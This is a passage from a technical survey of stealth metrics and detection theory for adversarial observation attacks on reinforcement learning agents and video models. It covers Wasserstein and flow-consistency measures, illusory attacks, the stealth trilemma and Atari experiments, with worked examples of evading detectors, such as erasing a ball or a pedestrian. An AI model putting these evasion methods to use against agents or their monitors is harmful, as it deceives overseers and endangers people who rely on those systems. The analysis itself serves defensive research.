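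Under such a budget, short movements count as small changes. In the 84 by 84 game frame used earlier, the ball has eight pixels, each 0.6 brighter than the background, for a total of 4.8 units of extra brightness. Moving it one pixel therefore uses 4.8 of the budget. The barely visible noise of ±1/255 uses at least 13.8, because 1/255 of brightness has to move at least one pixel from each of 3,528 pixels. With that 13.8, an attacker could instead move the ball almost three pixels, which is most of its width. L2 gives the opposite order, with 0.33 for the noise and 1.20 for moving the ball one pixel.

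A Wasserstein budget is harder to enforce than a pixel norm. Attack programs typically change the image slightly in the direction that most disturbs the network, and whenever the result exceeds the budget, they replace it with the nearest permitted image. Finding that image under a per-pixel limit only requires clipping each pixel, but under a Wasserstein limit it requires finding a transport plan. A full plan for the game frame has 7,056² entries, or almost 50 million.

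Sinkhorn's method makes such problems manageable by adding a small bonus for spreading mass over many routes. With that bonus, the best plan can be found by rescaling the rows and columns of a fixed matrix. The program scales the rows to match the masses in the first image, then the columns to match the second, and repeats until both fit. The resulting plan is slightly more diffuse than the exact one. A smaller bonus reduces this difference but requires more rounds.

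Measurements that form a line avoid this difficulty. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) attacks classifiers of medical time series and uses the exact one-dimensional solution. The attack fooled most of the classifiers it targeted. The paper also limits the Euclidean (L2) norm of the changes to make them more effective and harder to perceive. A Wasserstein limit alone allows an attack to shift a tall, narrow peak sideways, because the shift adds little to the Wasserstein distance, but the displaced peak could be easy to see in a heart trace, for example.

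### From one frame to the next

Sun and colleagues measure the Wasserstein-1 distance between two consecutive altered frames and treat a low value as a sign of history alignment. They formally define an altered frame as aligned if the valid frame nearest to it could follow, with nonzero probability, from what the agent has already seen. They use the distance as an approximation because this definition is hard to check directly.

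The approximation replaces a yes-or-no condition with an amount of movement, and the two can disagree. In Pong, the ball reappears near the middle of the screen after each point, which is a large but legal jump. A frozen picture has a distance of 0, the best possible score, even if the car is driving down a busy street. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the usual distance between consecutive true frames, and one far below the usual is as odd as one far above it.

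The result also depends on what counts as a place in the transport problem. If places are pixel positions, moving an object adds its extra brightness times the distance moved to the total. A program can instead ignore positions and compare only the two collections of brightness values. The places are then levels on the brightness scale, and the work consists of making pixels lighter or darker. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) explains that, for collections of equal size, the distance is found by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between values of the same rank. That paper applies the rule to learning errors rather than images, so a "Wasserstein-1 distance" in work on agents may have nothing to do with pixels.

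Sorting the two strips of five pixels gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, which differ by 2 in total, or 0.4 per pixel. If the bright pixel had only moved, the sorted lists would be identical and the distance would be 0.

The table compares the two versions for consecutive frames as the agent receives them. The frames are the same as before, and the ball stays still unless otherwise noted in the row. The version over positions scales each frame to a total mass of 1, because erasing the ball would otherwise leave the two frames with unequal masses.

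| Change from one received frame to the next | Distance over positions (pixels) | Distance over brightness values |
|---|---|---|
| The ball moves 2 pixels, as in normal play | 0.0045 | 0 |
| The ball jumps 40 pixels | 0.090 | 0 |
| The ball vanishes from the middle of the screen | about 0.073 | 0.0007 |
| The ball is still missing one frame later | 0 | 0 |
| Noise of ±15/255 appears | about 0.098 or more | 0.059 |
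| The noise continues in a new random pattern | about 0.098 or more | about 0 |

The position version gives about the same value when the ball vanishes as when it moves 32 pixels, because the ball's share of the brightness has to spread across the whole screen. The brightness version does not detect the 40-pixel jump at all. It also stops detecting the noise after the first noisy frame, because each new random pattern contains almost the same collection of values as the previous one. Neither version detects that the ball is still missing, so an attacker who erases it throughout an episode causes no spike after the first frame.

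Sun and colleagues describe the measure as the cost of moving pixel mass, which suggests that it takes pixel positions into account. They don't specify which version they computed or how they scaled it, so their values can't be converted into the distance an object moved. They say SHIFT-I is more consistent over time than SHIFT-O because its average in Freeway was 0.84 thousandths, compared with 0.89 for SHIFT-O. That difference is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.2 and 0.3.

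The paper also describes the comparison in two ways. The main text compares each altered frame with the previous altered frame, but the caption of an appendix table gives the previous true frame instead. The choice matters when an attack shifts every frame by the same single pixel. The shift cancels out between two altered frames, leaving only normal motion, but it adds a displacement to every reading if the previous frame is the true one. Each SHIFT attack has the same readings in the main text and the appendix table, which suggests that the caption is a mistake.

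### Limits on how fast the perturbation changes

A temporally coupled budget limits how much the perturbation may change between adjacent steps, usually in addition to a limit on each frame. Liang and colleagues studied such attacks before Sun and colleagues, who include one in their comparison. *TCRL* (2026), a paper on training agents that must also obey safety constraints, gives the rule as

‖δₜ − δₜ₊₁‖ ≤ ε̄ₜ,

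where δₜ is the perturbation at step t and ε̄ₜ is a limit that adapts over time. The paper argues that ruling out abrupt changes of direction lets an attacker carry out successive, stronger attacks while keeping some stability. The rule is therefore meant to make the attack stronger as well as smoother.

If the limits are 15/255 per frame and 3/255 between frames, a pixel needs five steps to reach its full change and ten to swing from 15 levels too bright to 15 levels too dark, so the noise can't flicker at full strength. With only the limit between frames, an attacker could fade out a stationary ball that is 153 levels brighter than the background. The fade would take 51 steps, with no visible jump between consecutive frames.

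Hiding a moving ball is harder under this rule. If the ball moves sideways by one pixel per step, the perturbation that hides it has to move too. At each step, two pixels at the back of the ball no longer need darkening and two at the front start to need it, so the largest change is 0.6 every time. A noise pattern that stays in place on the screen has a change of zero, but it might be noticeable because it looks like dirt on the lens with the scene moving behind it.

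A smoother perturbation also doesn't ensure a low Wasserstein distance between the frames. When Sun and colleagues tested one noise attack in Freeway, the distance averaged 0.00163 for the coupled version and 0.00134 for the uncoupled version, although the uncoupled results varied widely.

### Normalized Flow Consistency

Normalized Flow Consistency (NFC) measures whether a perturbation moves with the scene. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, use it to evaluate attacks on models that answer questions about videos. They first estimate the optical flow, which describes how each part of the picture moves between two frames. They then shift the previous perturbation along that flow and compare it with the current one:

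NFC = 1 − ‖W(δₜ₋₁) − δₜ‖₂ / ‖δₜ‖₂,

where W is the shift along the flow. A perturbation that follows the motion perfectly scores 1, and there is no lower limit. Two unrelated noise patterns of equal strength differ by about √2 times their own size, so they score about −0.41.

CAVALRY-V trains a neural network to produce the perturbation for each frame, with no pixel changing by more than 16/255. The training contains no explicit term for consistency over time. In its last phase, the network processes batches of frames from the same video, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues expect to encourage consistent perturbations. They report these scores:

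| Perturbation | NFC |
|---|---|
| CAVALRY-V | 0.84 |
| Uniform random noise | −0.53 |
| AnyAttack, which also uses a trained generator | −4.07 |
| GCMA, another generator | −5.99 |
| CWA and X-Transfer, which repeat a fixed pattern | not scored |

The authors interpret the negative scores as perturbations that move against the content of the video, but movement alone can't explain scores as low as −4.07. If two successive perturbations have the same strength, the lowest possible score is −1, when one is the exact negative of the other. A score of −4.07 requires the shifted perturbation to be at least 4.07 times as strong as the current one. If the published scores are averages over many frames, most of them could be due to a few frames where the perturbation suddenly weakened. NFC also differs between the start and end of an attack, since a perturbation that appears from nothing scores 0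 while one that fades to almost nothing scores far below zero.

AnyAttack may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was built to steer a model towards a chosen target but was tested with random ones. The fixed patterns would have made an informative comparison. They score 1 on a still background and lower when the camera pans, though they would be rated perfect in both cases under a temporally coupled budget. They were also nearly as harmful as CAVALRY-V. On MMBench-Video, a test of video understanding, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 1.88 on clean videos, 1.71 with the fixed X-Transfer pattern and 1.70 with CAVALRY-V.

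An attack can have a high NFC and still change the meaning of the scene. For example, a perturbation that erases a moving ball travels with the ball, so it scores 1 if the flow is accurate and the shift is clean. NFC also doesn't measure visibility, because doubling the strength of every perturbation leaves it unchanged. An agent under attack can't check either NFC or a temporally coupled budget, because calculating a perturbation requires the true frame.

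### From many readings to one number

Any measure that compares the frame the agent sees with the true frame at each step gives 200 values over a 200-step episode. The table shows four invented attacks on such an episode, scored with a measure like LPIPS, for which 0 means no change. Steps not mentioned are unaltered and score 0.

| Attack | Mean over the episode | Maximum | Highest average over 4 steps | Steps altered | Longest run |
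|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.02 at every step | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 200 | 200 |
| Spaced: 0.06 at every fourth step | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.015 | 50 | 1 |
| Burst: 0.30 at 20 steps in a row | 0.030 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 20 | 20 |
| Flash: 0.80 at a single step | 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.200 | 1 | 1 |

The flash is the stealthiest attack by mean but the most conspicuous by maximum. The constant attack has the lowest maximum but alters the most steps. Averaged over four steps, the spaced attack is the stealthiest and the burst is the most conspicuous. A paper could therefore truthfully call the flash, constant or spaced attack the stealthiest, depending on which summary it reports.

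Attacking fewer steps lowers the mean distortion over an episode, even if each altered frame looks just as bad. Suppose every altered frame has an SSIM of 0.60 and an LPIPS of 0.20. If the attacker alters only a quarter of the steps, the average over the whole episode is 0.90 for SSIM and 0.05 for LPIPS. Including the untouched frames cuts the distance from a perfect score to a quarter for both metrics. Averaging over only the altered frames and reporting their share separately avoids this.

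The reported share of attacked steps can also be misleading. Sun and colleagues tested their attacks at rates from 0.15 to 1.0. At a rate of 0.25, SHIFT-O leaves at least three quarters of the frames untouched. SHIFT-I keeps generating invented frames between attacks so that the false story stays consistent, and the rate only limits how often it steers those frames towards a harmful action. Averaging over the episode would therefore dilute SHIFT-O's readings but not SHIFT-I's. The paper's stealth readings avoid this problem because they come from attacks at a rate of 1.0.

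Their formal definition of trajectory faithfulness is stricter than an average over the episode. It requires the sum of the L2 differences between received and true frames over the last k steps to stay below a threshold, and their experiments use a history length k of 4. With such a short window, a burst of perturbation isn't averaged out over hundreds of clean frames. However, they report average SSIM and LPIPS values instead of this sum.

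Measures between consecutive frames depend on how the altered steps are arranged. If an attacker erases the ball in 50 non-adjacent frames, it vanishes and returns 50 times, making 100 jumps. If each jump has a position-based distance of 0.073 and the ball otherwise stays still, the mean over 199 transitions is 0.037. Erasing the ball in one block of 50 frames causes only two jumps and a mean of 0.0007. Spreading the attack out therefore makes it more conspicuous to a history observer, although SSIM and LPIPS against the true frames have the same mean in both cases.

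A rule based on runs of abnormal steps can reverse this again. One of Sun and colleagues' detectors raises an alarm only after three abnormal steps in a row. Erasing something from a single frame, with at least two clean frames on either side, produces only two abnormal transitions in a row, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. The maximum is unreliable for a different reason: a single legal jump, such as the ball returning to the middle after a point, may be larger than any change the attacker makes.

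The length of the episode also depends on whether the attack succeeds. If ten altered frames cause a crash at step 100 of a drive that would have lasted 200 steps, the share of altered frames is 10% rather than 5%. A more effective attack can therefore look less stealthy when its changes are averaged over the episode, even if it altered the same frames as a less effective one.

### Stealth as touching little

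Some researchers treat the number of alterations as a measure of stealth in its own right. Lin and colleagues took this view when they timed their attacks on Atari agents. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) criticized attacks that perturb every state uniformly, because some states are more vulnerable than others. Their method, STAR, masks out perturbations that contribute little to the attack, and they count this reduction as stealth.

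Attacking fewer steps reduces the damage more in some tasks than in others. Sun and colleagues attacked agents protected by DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true frame from the agent's history. In Pong, the SHIFT-O attack reduced the return from 21.0 to −0.6 when it attacked 15% of the steps and to −14.0 when it attacked all of them, so the partial attack caused 62% of the loss caused by the full one. The corresponding figure was 63% in the driving simulator AirSim, 21% in Freeway and under 2% in the shooting game Doom, although the Doom scores varied greatly between runs when every step was attacked.

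SHIFT attacks when the gap between the highest and lowest action values in the current situation is large. The gap is 110 points at the crosswalk described earlier and close to zero on an empty road. The attacks therefore cluster around dangerous moments and are likely to come in runs, when a safety driver would probably be watching the road closely. A count of altered steps doesn't show this timing.

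Counting altered frames is a reasonable measure when somebody inspects only a sample of frames. An inspector who examines 10 random frames out of 200 has a 5% chance of seeing the only altered one, but about a 95% chance of seeing at least one if 50 are altered. If a program examines every frame and can detect the attack from a single altered one, altering fewer frames doesn't help the attacker avoid detection.

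Counting altered pixels over a whole episode worsens the problem that L0 has in a single frame. Erasing the ball in the ten frames before it reaches the paddle changes about 0.006% of the pixel values in a 200-step episode, while adding noise of one brightness level to every frame changes all of them.

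## Theories of when an attack can be detected

A detector that runs alongside the agent has no access to the true frames, so it has to test whether the frames it receives behave as they would without an attack. Two theories describe when this can succeed. The statistical theory compares the probability of whole sequences with and without an attack, and sets limits that apply to every detector. The geometric theory, which Sun and colleagues proposed, classifies altered frames by their distance from frames the environment could produce.

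### Two kinds of error

Statisticians treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the sequence is normal or that an attacker has altered it. A detector raises a false alarm on a normal sequence with probability α and misses an attack with probability β. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, since one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every attack. A detector that ignores the frames and raises an alarm at random with probability p has α = p and β = 1 − p. These rates sum to 1 for any p, so a useful detector must bring the sum below 1.

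The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed sequence under attack divided by its probability in normal operation. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, if a test raises an alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a threshold, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer attacks. Calculating the ratio requires knowing how the attacker behaves. Designers of real detectors rarely know this, so their detectors usually do worse.

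The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of such a ratio. If N(x) is the probability of sequence x in normal operation and A(x) its probability under attack, then

D(N‖A) = Σ N(x) ln [N(x)/A(x)].

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and 0.69 nats make one bit.

Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, studied attackers who disguise their interference as the natural disturbances of a machine. They justify the divergence D as a measure of stealth with two inequalities that no detector can escape:

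α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2) and α + β ≥ ½e^(−D).

When the divergence D is 0, the first inequality implies that α + β ≥ 1, so no detector beats random guessing. The two error rates can still differ, for example α = 0.03 and β = 0.97, although Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both equal one half.

The criterion came to this field from research on hidden messages. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) considers a prison warden who reads inmates' letters to decide whether they contain a hidden message. If the warden never accuses an innocent writer, the chance of missing a hidden message is at least 2^(−D), where D is the divergence in bits. Cachin also uses the standard result that processing data can't increase the divergence. Reconstruction errors and Wasserstein distances between received frames are calculated from the received sequence, so the same limits apply to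 any detector built on them. The theory doesn't cover SSIM and LPIPS scores against the true frame, because calculating them requires more than the received sequence.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues define an ε-illusory attack as the attack that most reduces the victim's return while keeping D(N‖A) at or below ε. N and A describe everything the victim observes and does over an episode. The attacker chooses each observation using the true state and the victim's whole history. A perfect illusory attack sometimes changes what the victim sees but keeps D(N‖A) at exactly zero.

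The paper's one-step example shows how this is possible. The environment starts in a rare state with probability 1/3 or a common state with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions, which ends the episode. The returns in the paper correspond to rewards of 2 for the right action in the rare state, 1/2 for the right action in the common state, and 0 for a wrong action. Without an attack, the expected return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

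An unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. The agent then sees the rare state in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third. To stay undetectable, the attacker always lies about the rare state but lies about the common state only half the time. The agent now sees the rare state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. It acts correctly only when the state is common and the attacker tells the truth, which gives a return of 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

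The table adds an attack that misreports the common state three quarters of the time. The last column gives the lowest sum of error rates that any detector can reach from a single episode.

| Attack | Share of episodes that show the rare state | Return | D(N‖A) in nats | Lowest α + β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | not applicable |
| Perfect illusory | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.057 | 5/6 |
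| Unrestricted | 2/3 | 0 | 0.231 | 2/3 |

The attacker can therefore do five sixths of the possible damage with no risk of being detected from the observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues report a divergence of about 0.11 for the unrestricted attack, roughly half the value calculated from these probabilities.

Repetition helps the detector only if the divergence is above zero. Over 21 episodes with the unrestricted attack, the divergence grows to 4.85 nats, and a detector that raises an alarm when it has seen the rare state at least 11 times has a false alarm rate and a miss rate of about 6% each. The two inequalities are valid but can be very loose. At this divergence, the first places no limit on the error rates, and the second requires only that they sum to at least 0.4%, while this detector's rates sum to about 12%.

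The perfect attack requires the attacker to randomize and the environment to be uncertain. No fixed rule other than telling the truth keeps the frequencies at 1/3 and 2/3. If a game always opens with the same frame and responds to each action in only one way, the only normal sequence for the agent's actions is the true one, so any false sequence can be detected.

In longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues exploited symmetry. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they first showed the agent the mirror image of the true starting position. They then used the task's physics to compute each new observation from the previous false one and the agent's action. The return fell from 500 to 30, and an automatic detector flagged these episodes about as often as clean ones. The method was much less effective in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where it reduced the return only from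 958 to 679, while an attack with a norm budget and no limit on detectability reduced it to −762.

The guarantee covers only the signals that the theory defines as observations. In the one-step example, an agent that acts correctly always earns 2 or 1/2. Under the perfect attack it earns 0 in two thirds of the episodes, so an agent that received its true reward would notice at once. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim works out its reward from the same false observations. An independent sensor would also break the guarantee unless the attacker controlled it.

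The guarantee depends just as much on the model of normal behaviour. Cachin gives the example of a perfectly encrypted message, which looks like a string of random bits. It would be undetectable if inmates normally sent random bits, but no warden would allow such letters. Similarly, a driving sequence that matches the designers' recordings may still look odd to a passenger who knows the road.

### Which way the divergence runs

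The divergence isn't symmetric, and papers differ on which direction they use. Cachin and Franzmeyer et al. average over normal sequences, which gives D(N‖A), while Patil et al. average over attacked ones, which gives D(A‖N). The inequalities above hold for both directions, but the two values can be far apart.

Suppose that one drive in ten normally includes a pedestrian, and an attacker removes every pedestrian so cleanly that each drive looks ordinary. Because attacked drives never include the pedestrians that normal drives sometimes do, D(N‖A) is infinite and the attack exceeds any ε. Yet a single drive without pedestrians is weak evidence of an attack. Even the best detector has error rates that sum to 0.9 on one drive, and D(A‖N) is only 0.105. The evidence grows over many drives, since the probability of 44 normal drives in a row without a pedestrian is below 1%.

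The values swap if the attacker leaves 99 of every 100 drives unchanged and shows an impossible frame in the other one. D(N‖A) is then 0.01 and D(A‖N) is infinite. A detector that recognizes the impossible frame never raises a false alarm, but it detects only 1% of the attacked drives.

### Divergence and distance

The definition of an illusory attack does not use the true frame. A(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all the true situations that could lie behind what the victim saw, so it depends only on the received sequence. If the two states in the one-step example were an all-black and an all-white screen, the perfect attack would change every pixel by the maximum amount in two thirds of the episodes and still have a divergence of zero.

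Conversely, a tiny change can be easy to detect. Noise of ±1/255 is practically invisible in the example game frame. But the plain background of a normal frame always has a brightness of exactly 0.3, so a program that checks the background for other values detects the attack from one frame without false alarms.

Patil and colleagues show that the divergence reduces to a squared distance when a detector can monitor the disturbance directly and knows the statistics of its natural part. It then equals half the expected squared size of the attacker's added bias, summed over time. The same formula, with the squared size divided by the noise variance, applies to a camera whose sensor adds independent Gaussian noise to each pixel, if the detector knows the clean image. If the noise has a standard deviation of two brightness levels, a known pattern of ±1 level over 7,056 pixels produces a divergence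 of 7,056/8 = 882 nats. A detector looking for that pattern would practically never err, even though the pattern is weaker than the sensor noise. An L2 budget therefore limits detectability for a reference observer when the noise is known, but gives no such assurance for an observer who has only the history.

Before illusory attacks existed, Russo and Proutiere (2021) objected to distance limits in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*. They argued that a small change isn't necessarily stealthy, because stealth depends on the victim's detection method and on how the environment normally moves from one state to the next. They considered a distance limit useful mainly when the victim has a reference signal for comparison. Their attacks alter the agent's actions on the way to the environment, and they left attacks on observations to future work.

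Their theory also covers how long detection takes. The victim doesn't know when an attack will start, so it watches for a change in how the environment behaves. Let I be the information rate, the average divergence per step, D(A‖N), once the attack is under way. If the detector may raise one false alarm every T steps on average, its worst-case expected delay is at least about ln(T)/I for large T. With one false alarm every 10,000 steps, this bound is about 40 steps at I = 0.23 and about 920 at I = 0.01. A method called CUSUM approaches the bound by adding up log-likelihood ratios and resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative.

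Russo and Proutiere tested the idea on a simulated warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. They compared two attacks that were set to do similar damage, one with a distance limit on the altered action and one with a limit on the information rate. The attack with the information limit took about three times as long to detect.

Detecting an attack after 40 steps does not help if the car reaches the crosswalk in 10. Patil and colleagues warn that the divergence may be a poor measure of stealth for short sequences, where results about long-run error rates are of little use.

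### Estimating the divergence for images

A table of two probabilities is enough for the one-step example, but for images the theory requires the probabilities of whole sequences of frames. A single grey frame of 84 by 84 pixels can take more than 10^16,992 different values, so there are far too many sequences to tabulate, and learning their probabilities from samples is hardly easier. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite a result that the error of a standard estimator shrinks with the number of samples n as n^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as many samples in one dimension and 38 times as many in 17. In 7,056 dimensions, one for each pixel in a frame, it would take about 10^531 times as many if the pixels had no structure that a model could exploit.

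The hidden true states also make the divergence hard to estimate. For each sequence the victim might see, the attacker has to average over all the true histories that could have produced it, then take the logarithm. With only a few samples, this gives a biased estimate. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the nested average by computing an upper bound on the part of the divergence that contains it.

Their learned attacks simplify this further by replacing the divergence with the squared distance between the observation shown and the one that the physics predicts from the previous observation and action, averaged over the last 50 steps. The observations in their four tasks are lists of at most 17 numbers, not images. With pixels, this penalty would have the same problem as the L2 norm, because it would be more than eight times as large for visible noise of ±15/255 as for a vanished ball.

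*CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that use a learned model of their environment, includes an image version of the illusory attack. This version penalizes the L2 or LPIPS distance between the altered frame and a prediction of the clean one, and keeps the altered frame within a fixed budget around the true frame. The budget rules out anything like the mirrored start in CartPole, so the results are evidence about small perturbations with an added penalty and provide little evidence about illusory attacks in the original sense.

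### Five definitions

Sun and colleagues write that the illusory attack does not scale to images, and they replace probabilities with distances. They define valid frames as those that the environment can produce under some policy, then look for the valid frame nearest to the altered one in L2 distance.

| Property | Definition | Measure used in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Some policy can reach the frame from the start of an episode | None |
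| Realistic | The nearest valid frame is at most δ₁ away | Reconstruction error |
| Semantics-changing | A nearest valid frame differs from the true frame | None |
| History-aligned | A nearest valid frame could follow the last k received frames with nonzero probability | Wasserstein-1 distance between consecutive altered frames |
| Trajectory-faithful | The L2 distances between received and true frames over the last k steps sum to at most δ₂ | SSIM and LPIPS against the true frame |

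Semantic change has no measure of its own, and the paper reports the agent's return and the deviation rate instead.

The definition of semantic change sensibly counts a small movement of the ball as a change of meaning but does not count random noise, even when the noise changes the frame more. Random noise of ±15/255 moves the example frame by 4.94 in L2 distance, but the true frame remains the nearest valid one because no other position of the ball fits the noisy frame better. Moving the ball by one pixel changes the frame by only 1.20 but produces a different valid frame.

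However, this definition of a semantic change has no connection to the agent's decision. Showing a parked car one pixel to the left counts as a semantic change, and so does changing a digit on the scoreboard. The definition can also conflict with how Sun and colleagues apply it. They write that Korkmaz's whole-image changes barely alter the meaning of a Pong frame, because the ball keeps its distance from the paddles. But if everything moves up by a pixel, the nearest valid frame is probably one in which the ball and paddles are a pixel higher and the border hasn't moved. That isn't the true frame, so the shift changes the meaning under the definition.

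The definition of realism relies on L2 distance, which changes little when a small object is added. A Pong frame with two balls is impossible, but adding a second ball to the example frame puts it only 1.70 from a valid frame, while adding noise of ±8/255 puts it 2.64 away. Any threshold high enough to classify the noisy frame as realistic therefore also classifies the two-ball frame as realistic.

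History alignment requires only that a frame be possible, so frames can be aligned at every step and still add up to a conspicuous sequence. Suppose that one pedestrian in a hundred turns back halfway across the road. An attacker who shows every pedestrian turning back satisfies the definition each time. But each such crossing is 100 times more probable under attack, so after three of them the likelihood ratio is a million to one. A perfect illusory attack shows only valid and history-aligned frames, because every sequence it produces also occurs normally.

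If a pedestrian vanishes in full view, the received history becomes impossible, and the probability of any frame that follows it is undefined. With a window of k = 4 frames, the definition applies again once the frames showing the pedestrian have left the window, and an empty crosswalk is then a normal successor to four empty crosswalks.

### When a measure passes and the definition fails

An autoencoder may reconstruct an impossible frame accurately or a rare but valid one badly, so its error gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the nearest valid frame. The SHIFT attacks adjust each altered frame to reduce the error of an autoencoder trained on normal frames, and the paper then uses this kind of error as evidence of realism. A low error then shows mainly that the adjustment worked, as with an LPIPS value that an attacker has minimized.

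The Wasserstein distance gives a frozen picture a perfect score, and it can also miss a mismatch between the frames and the agent's actions. SHIFT-I withholds the agent's latest action from the image generator, so that the generated frame can show the result of a different action. But the definition of alignment takes the agent's policy as given. If the agent always brakes in the situation it has just seen, a frame that could only follow from driving on has zero probability and isn't aligned. An agent that compares its own actions with the motion in the frames might notice the mismatch, even if every pair of frames looks smooth.

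SSIM can also rank alterations differently from the sum of L2 distances that it replaces. Brightening the whole example frame by 15/255 gives a mean SSIM of about 0.98, and erasing the ball gives nearly the same score. But over four steps, the L2 distances add up to 19.8 for the brighter frame and only 6.8 for the erased ball. With a threshold of 10 on that sum, the erased ball would count as faithful and the slightly brighter frame as unfaithful.

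### The trilemma

Sun and colleagues propose that existing attacks achieve only two of three properties: semantic change, history alignment and trajectory faithfulness. Small noise fits the history and stays close to the true frames, but it doesn't change the meaning of the scene. SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian and keeps the rest of the scene close to the truth, but the disappearance doesn't fit the history. SHIFT-I shows a car that has already passed the crosswalk, which fits the history but departs from the true frames. Sun and colleagues cite their measurements in Freeway as support.

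If the agent has seen only true frames so far and the environment is fully predictable, only the true next frame fits the history. An attacker who wants to change that frame's meaning must therefore make it inconsistent with the earlier frames. The attacker could instead have falsified the earlier frames too, but a false history usually diverges from the true one as the agent acts on it.

The argument weakens when the environment is uncertain. For example, a pedestrian may or may not step out from behind a parked van. If the pedestrian steps out, the attacker can keep showing an empty road, which follows naturally from the earlier frames. The false frame differs from the true one only in a small region, so it can also count as faithful, and the change matters a great deal to the driver. All three properties therefore hold for a while. They may fail once the car is so close that the pedestrian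 fills much of the true frame, but by then it may be too late to brake.

The definitions alone don't rule out the combination either. An attacker who shows a parked car one pixel to the left throughout a drive satisfies all three but achieves nothing. The trilemma is interesting only if a semantic change must affect what the agent should do, and the formal definition doesn't require this.

Sun and colleagues present the trilemma, which they call "fundamental", as a claim about current methods. They do not prove that the three properties exclude one another, and they describe finding an attack that better satisfies all three as an open problem.

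## Experiments with noise and whole-image changes

Papers on noise attacks against agents usually report a pixel budget and the reward the agent lost. A few also measure how the altered frames look, and the results differ widely between attacks with the same budget. Other attacks slightly tilt, shift or blur the whole image. These changes can exceed any ordinary pixel budget and still score better than noise on a perceptual measure.

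### Tilts, shifts and blur in Atari games

Korkmaz applied LPIPS to attacks on game-playing agents in a study of five Atari games. The agents used Double DQN, a refinement of the deep Q-network. The noise attack searched at every step for the smallest change that would make the agent pick another action. The six whole-image changes needed no knowledge of the agent, and their settings were fixed for each game. Korkmaz averaged LPIPS over the steps of an episode and measured damage as a fraction of the score the agent could lose, where 1 means the agent fell to the game's minimum score. The table gives the averages over ten runs for two of the games.

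| Change | LPIPS in Pong | Damage in Pong | LPIPS in BankHeist | Damage in BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise | 0.613 | 0.995 | 0.066 | 0.982 |
| Perspective change | 0.014 | 0.996 | 0.040 | 0.998 |
| Median blur | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.979 |
| Rotation | 0.102 | 0.990 | 0.052 | 0.997 |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 0.246 | 1.000 | 0.049 | 0.985 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.219 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.966 |
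| Compression artefacts | 0.251 | 0.962 | 0.024 | 0.980 |

In Pong, the agent lost nearly every point under both the noise and the perspective change, but LPIPS was 44 times higher for the noise. Across all five games, the whole-image changes had a lower LPIPS than the noise in 27 of 30 comparisons. The three exceptions were blur and compression artefacts in TimePilot, and blur in BankHeist. The BankHeist blur did about as much damage as the noise, and its LPIPS was two and a half times as high.

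Korkmaz concludes that pixel norms are a doubtful measure of what people can notice. The results show that an attack can have a low LPIPS even when its pixel norm is not small. They are weaker evidence that noise has to be conspicuous to work, because Korkmaz published the settings for most of the whole-image changes but not the size of the noise, and earlier attacks had halved the scores of Atari agents with changes of a quarter of a brightness level.

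Pong's blank background may also inflate the LPIPS of noise. LPIPS scales the activation vector at every position to length 1, so where the background barely activates the network, faint noise could completely change the mix of features. In BankHeist, where a maze fills the screen, the same kind of attack had an LPIPS of only 0.066.

The perspective change moved the corners of the Pong picture by up to three pixels, and the shift moved the whole picture two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other. Both left the agent with almost the lowest possible score, but the shift's LPIPS was 17 times that of the perspective change.

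A median filter blurs an image by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes anything too small to fill half of that neighbourhood. In the example frame used earlier, a 3 by 3 pixel filter trims the ball from four pixels wide to two, and a 5 by 5 filter erases it. Korkmaz used the smaller filter in Pong and the larger one in BankHeist, Riverraid and TimePilot. The agent's score of −21 in Pong may therefore be partly due to the ball shrinking or vanishing, even though the blurred images had an LPIPS of just 0.035.

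The brightness change in Riverraid is almost certainly visible, although Korkmaz describes the whole-image changes as visually imperceptible. It multiplies every pixel by 2.4 and subtracts 275, so on a scale from 0 to 255, everything darker than 115 turns black and everything brighter than 220 turns white. Objects disappear if both they and their surroundings are darker than 115. Even so, the change had an LPIPS of 0.215, lower than the 0.271 of the noise in that game.

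The same objection applies to the rotations. Korkmaz turned the Pong picture by three degrees, which makes its horizontal walls slope by more than four pixels across an 84-pixel frame. A person who knows the game would probably notice the tilt without seeing the original. The LPIPS for this rotation is also uncertain. Pong and TimePilot have the same published value and standard error, 0.1020 ± 0.0115, although the TimePilot picture was turned by five degrees, so one of the entries may be a copying mistake.

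LPIPS also compares each tilted frame only with the true frame from the same moment, so a given frame gets the same score whether the tilt was there from the start or appeared in the middle of a rally. A history observer would see the picture jump only in the second case.

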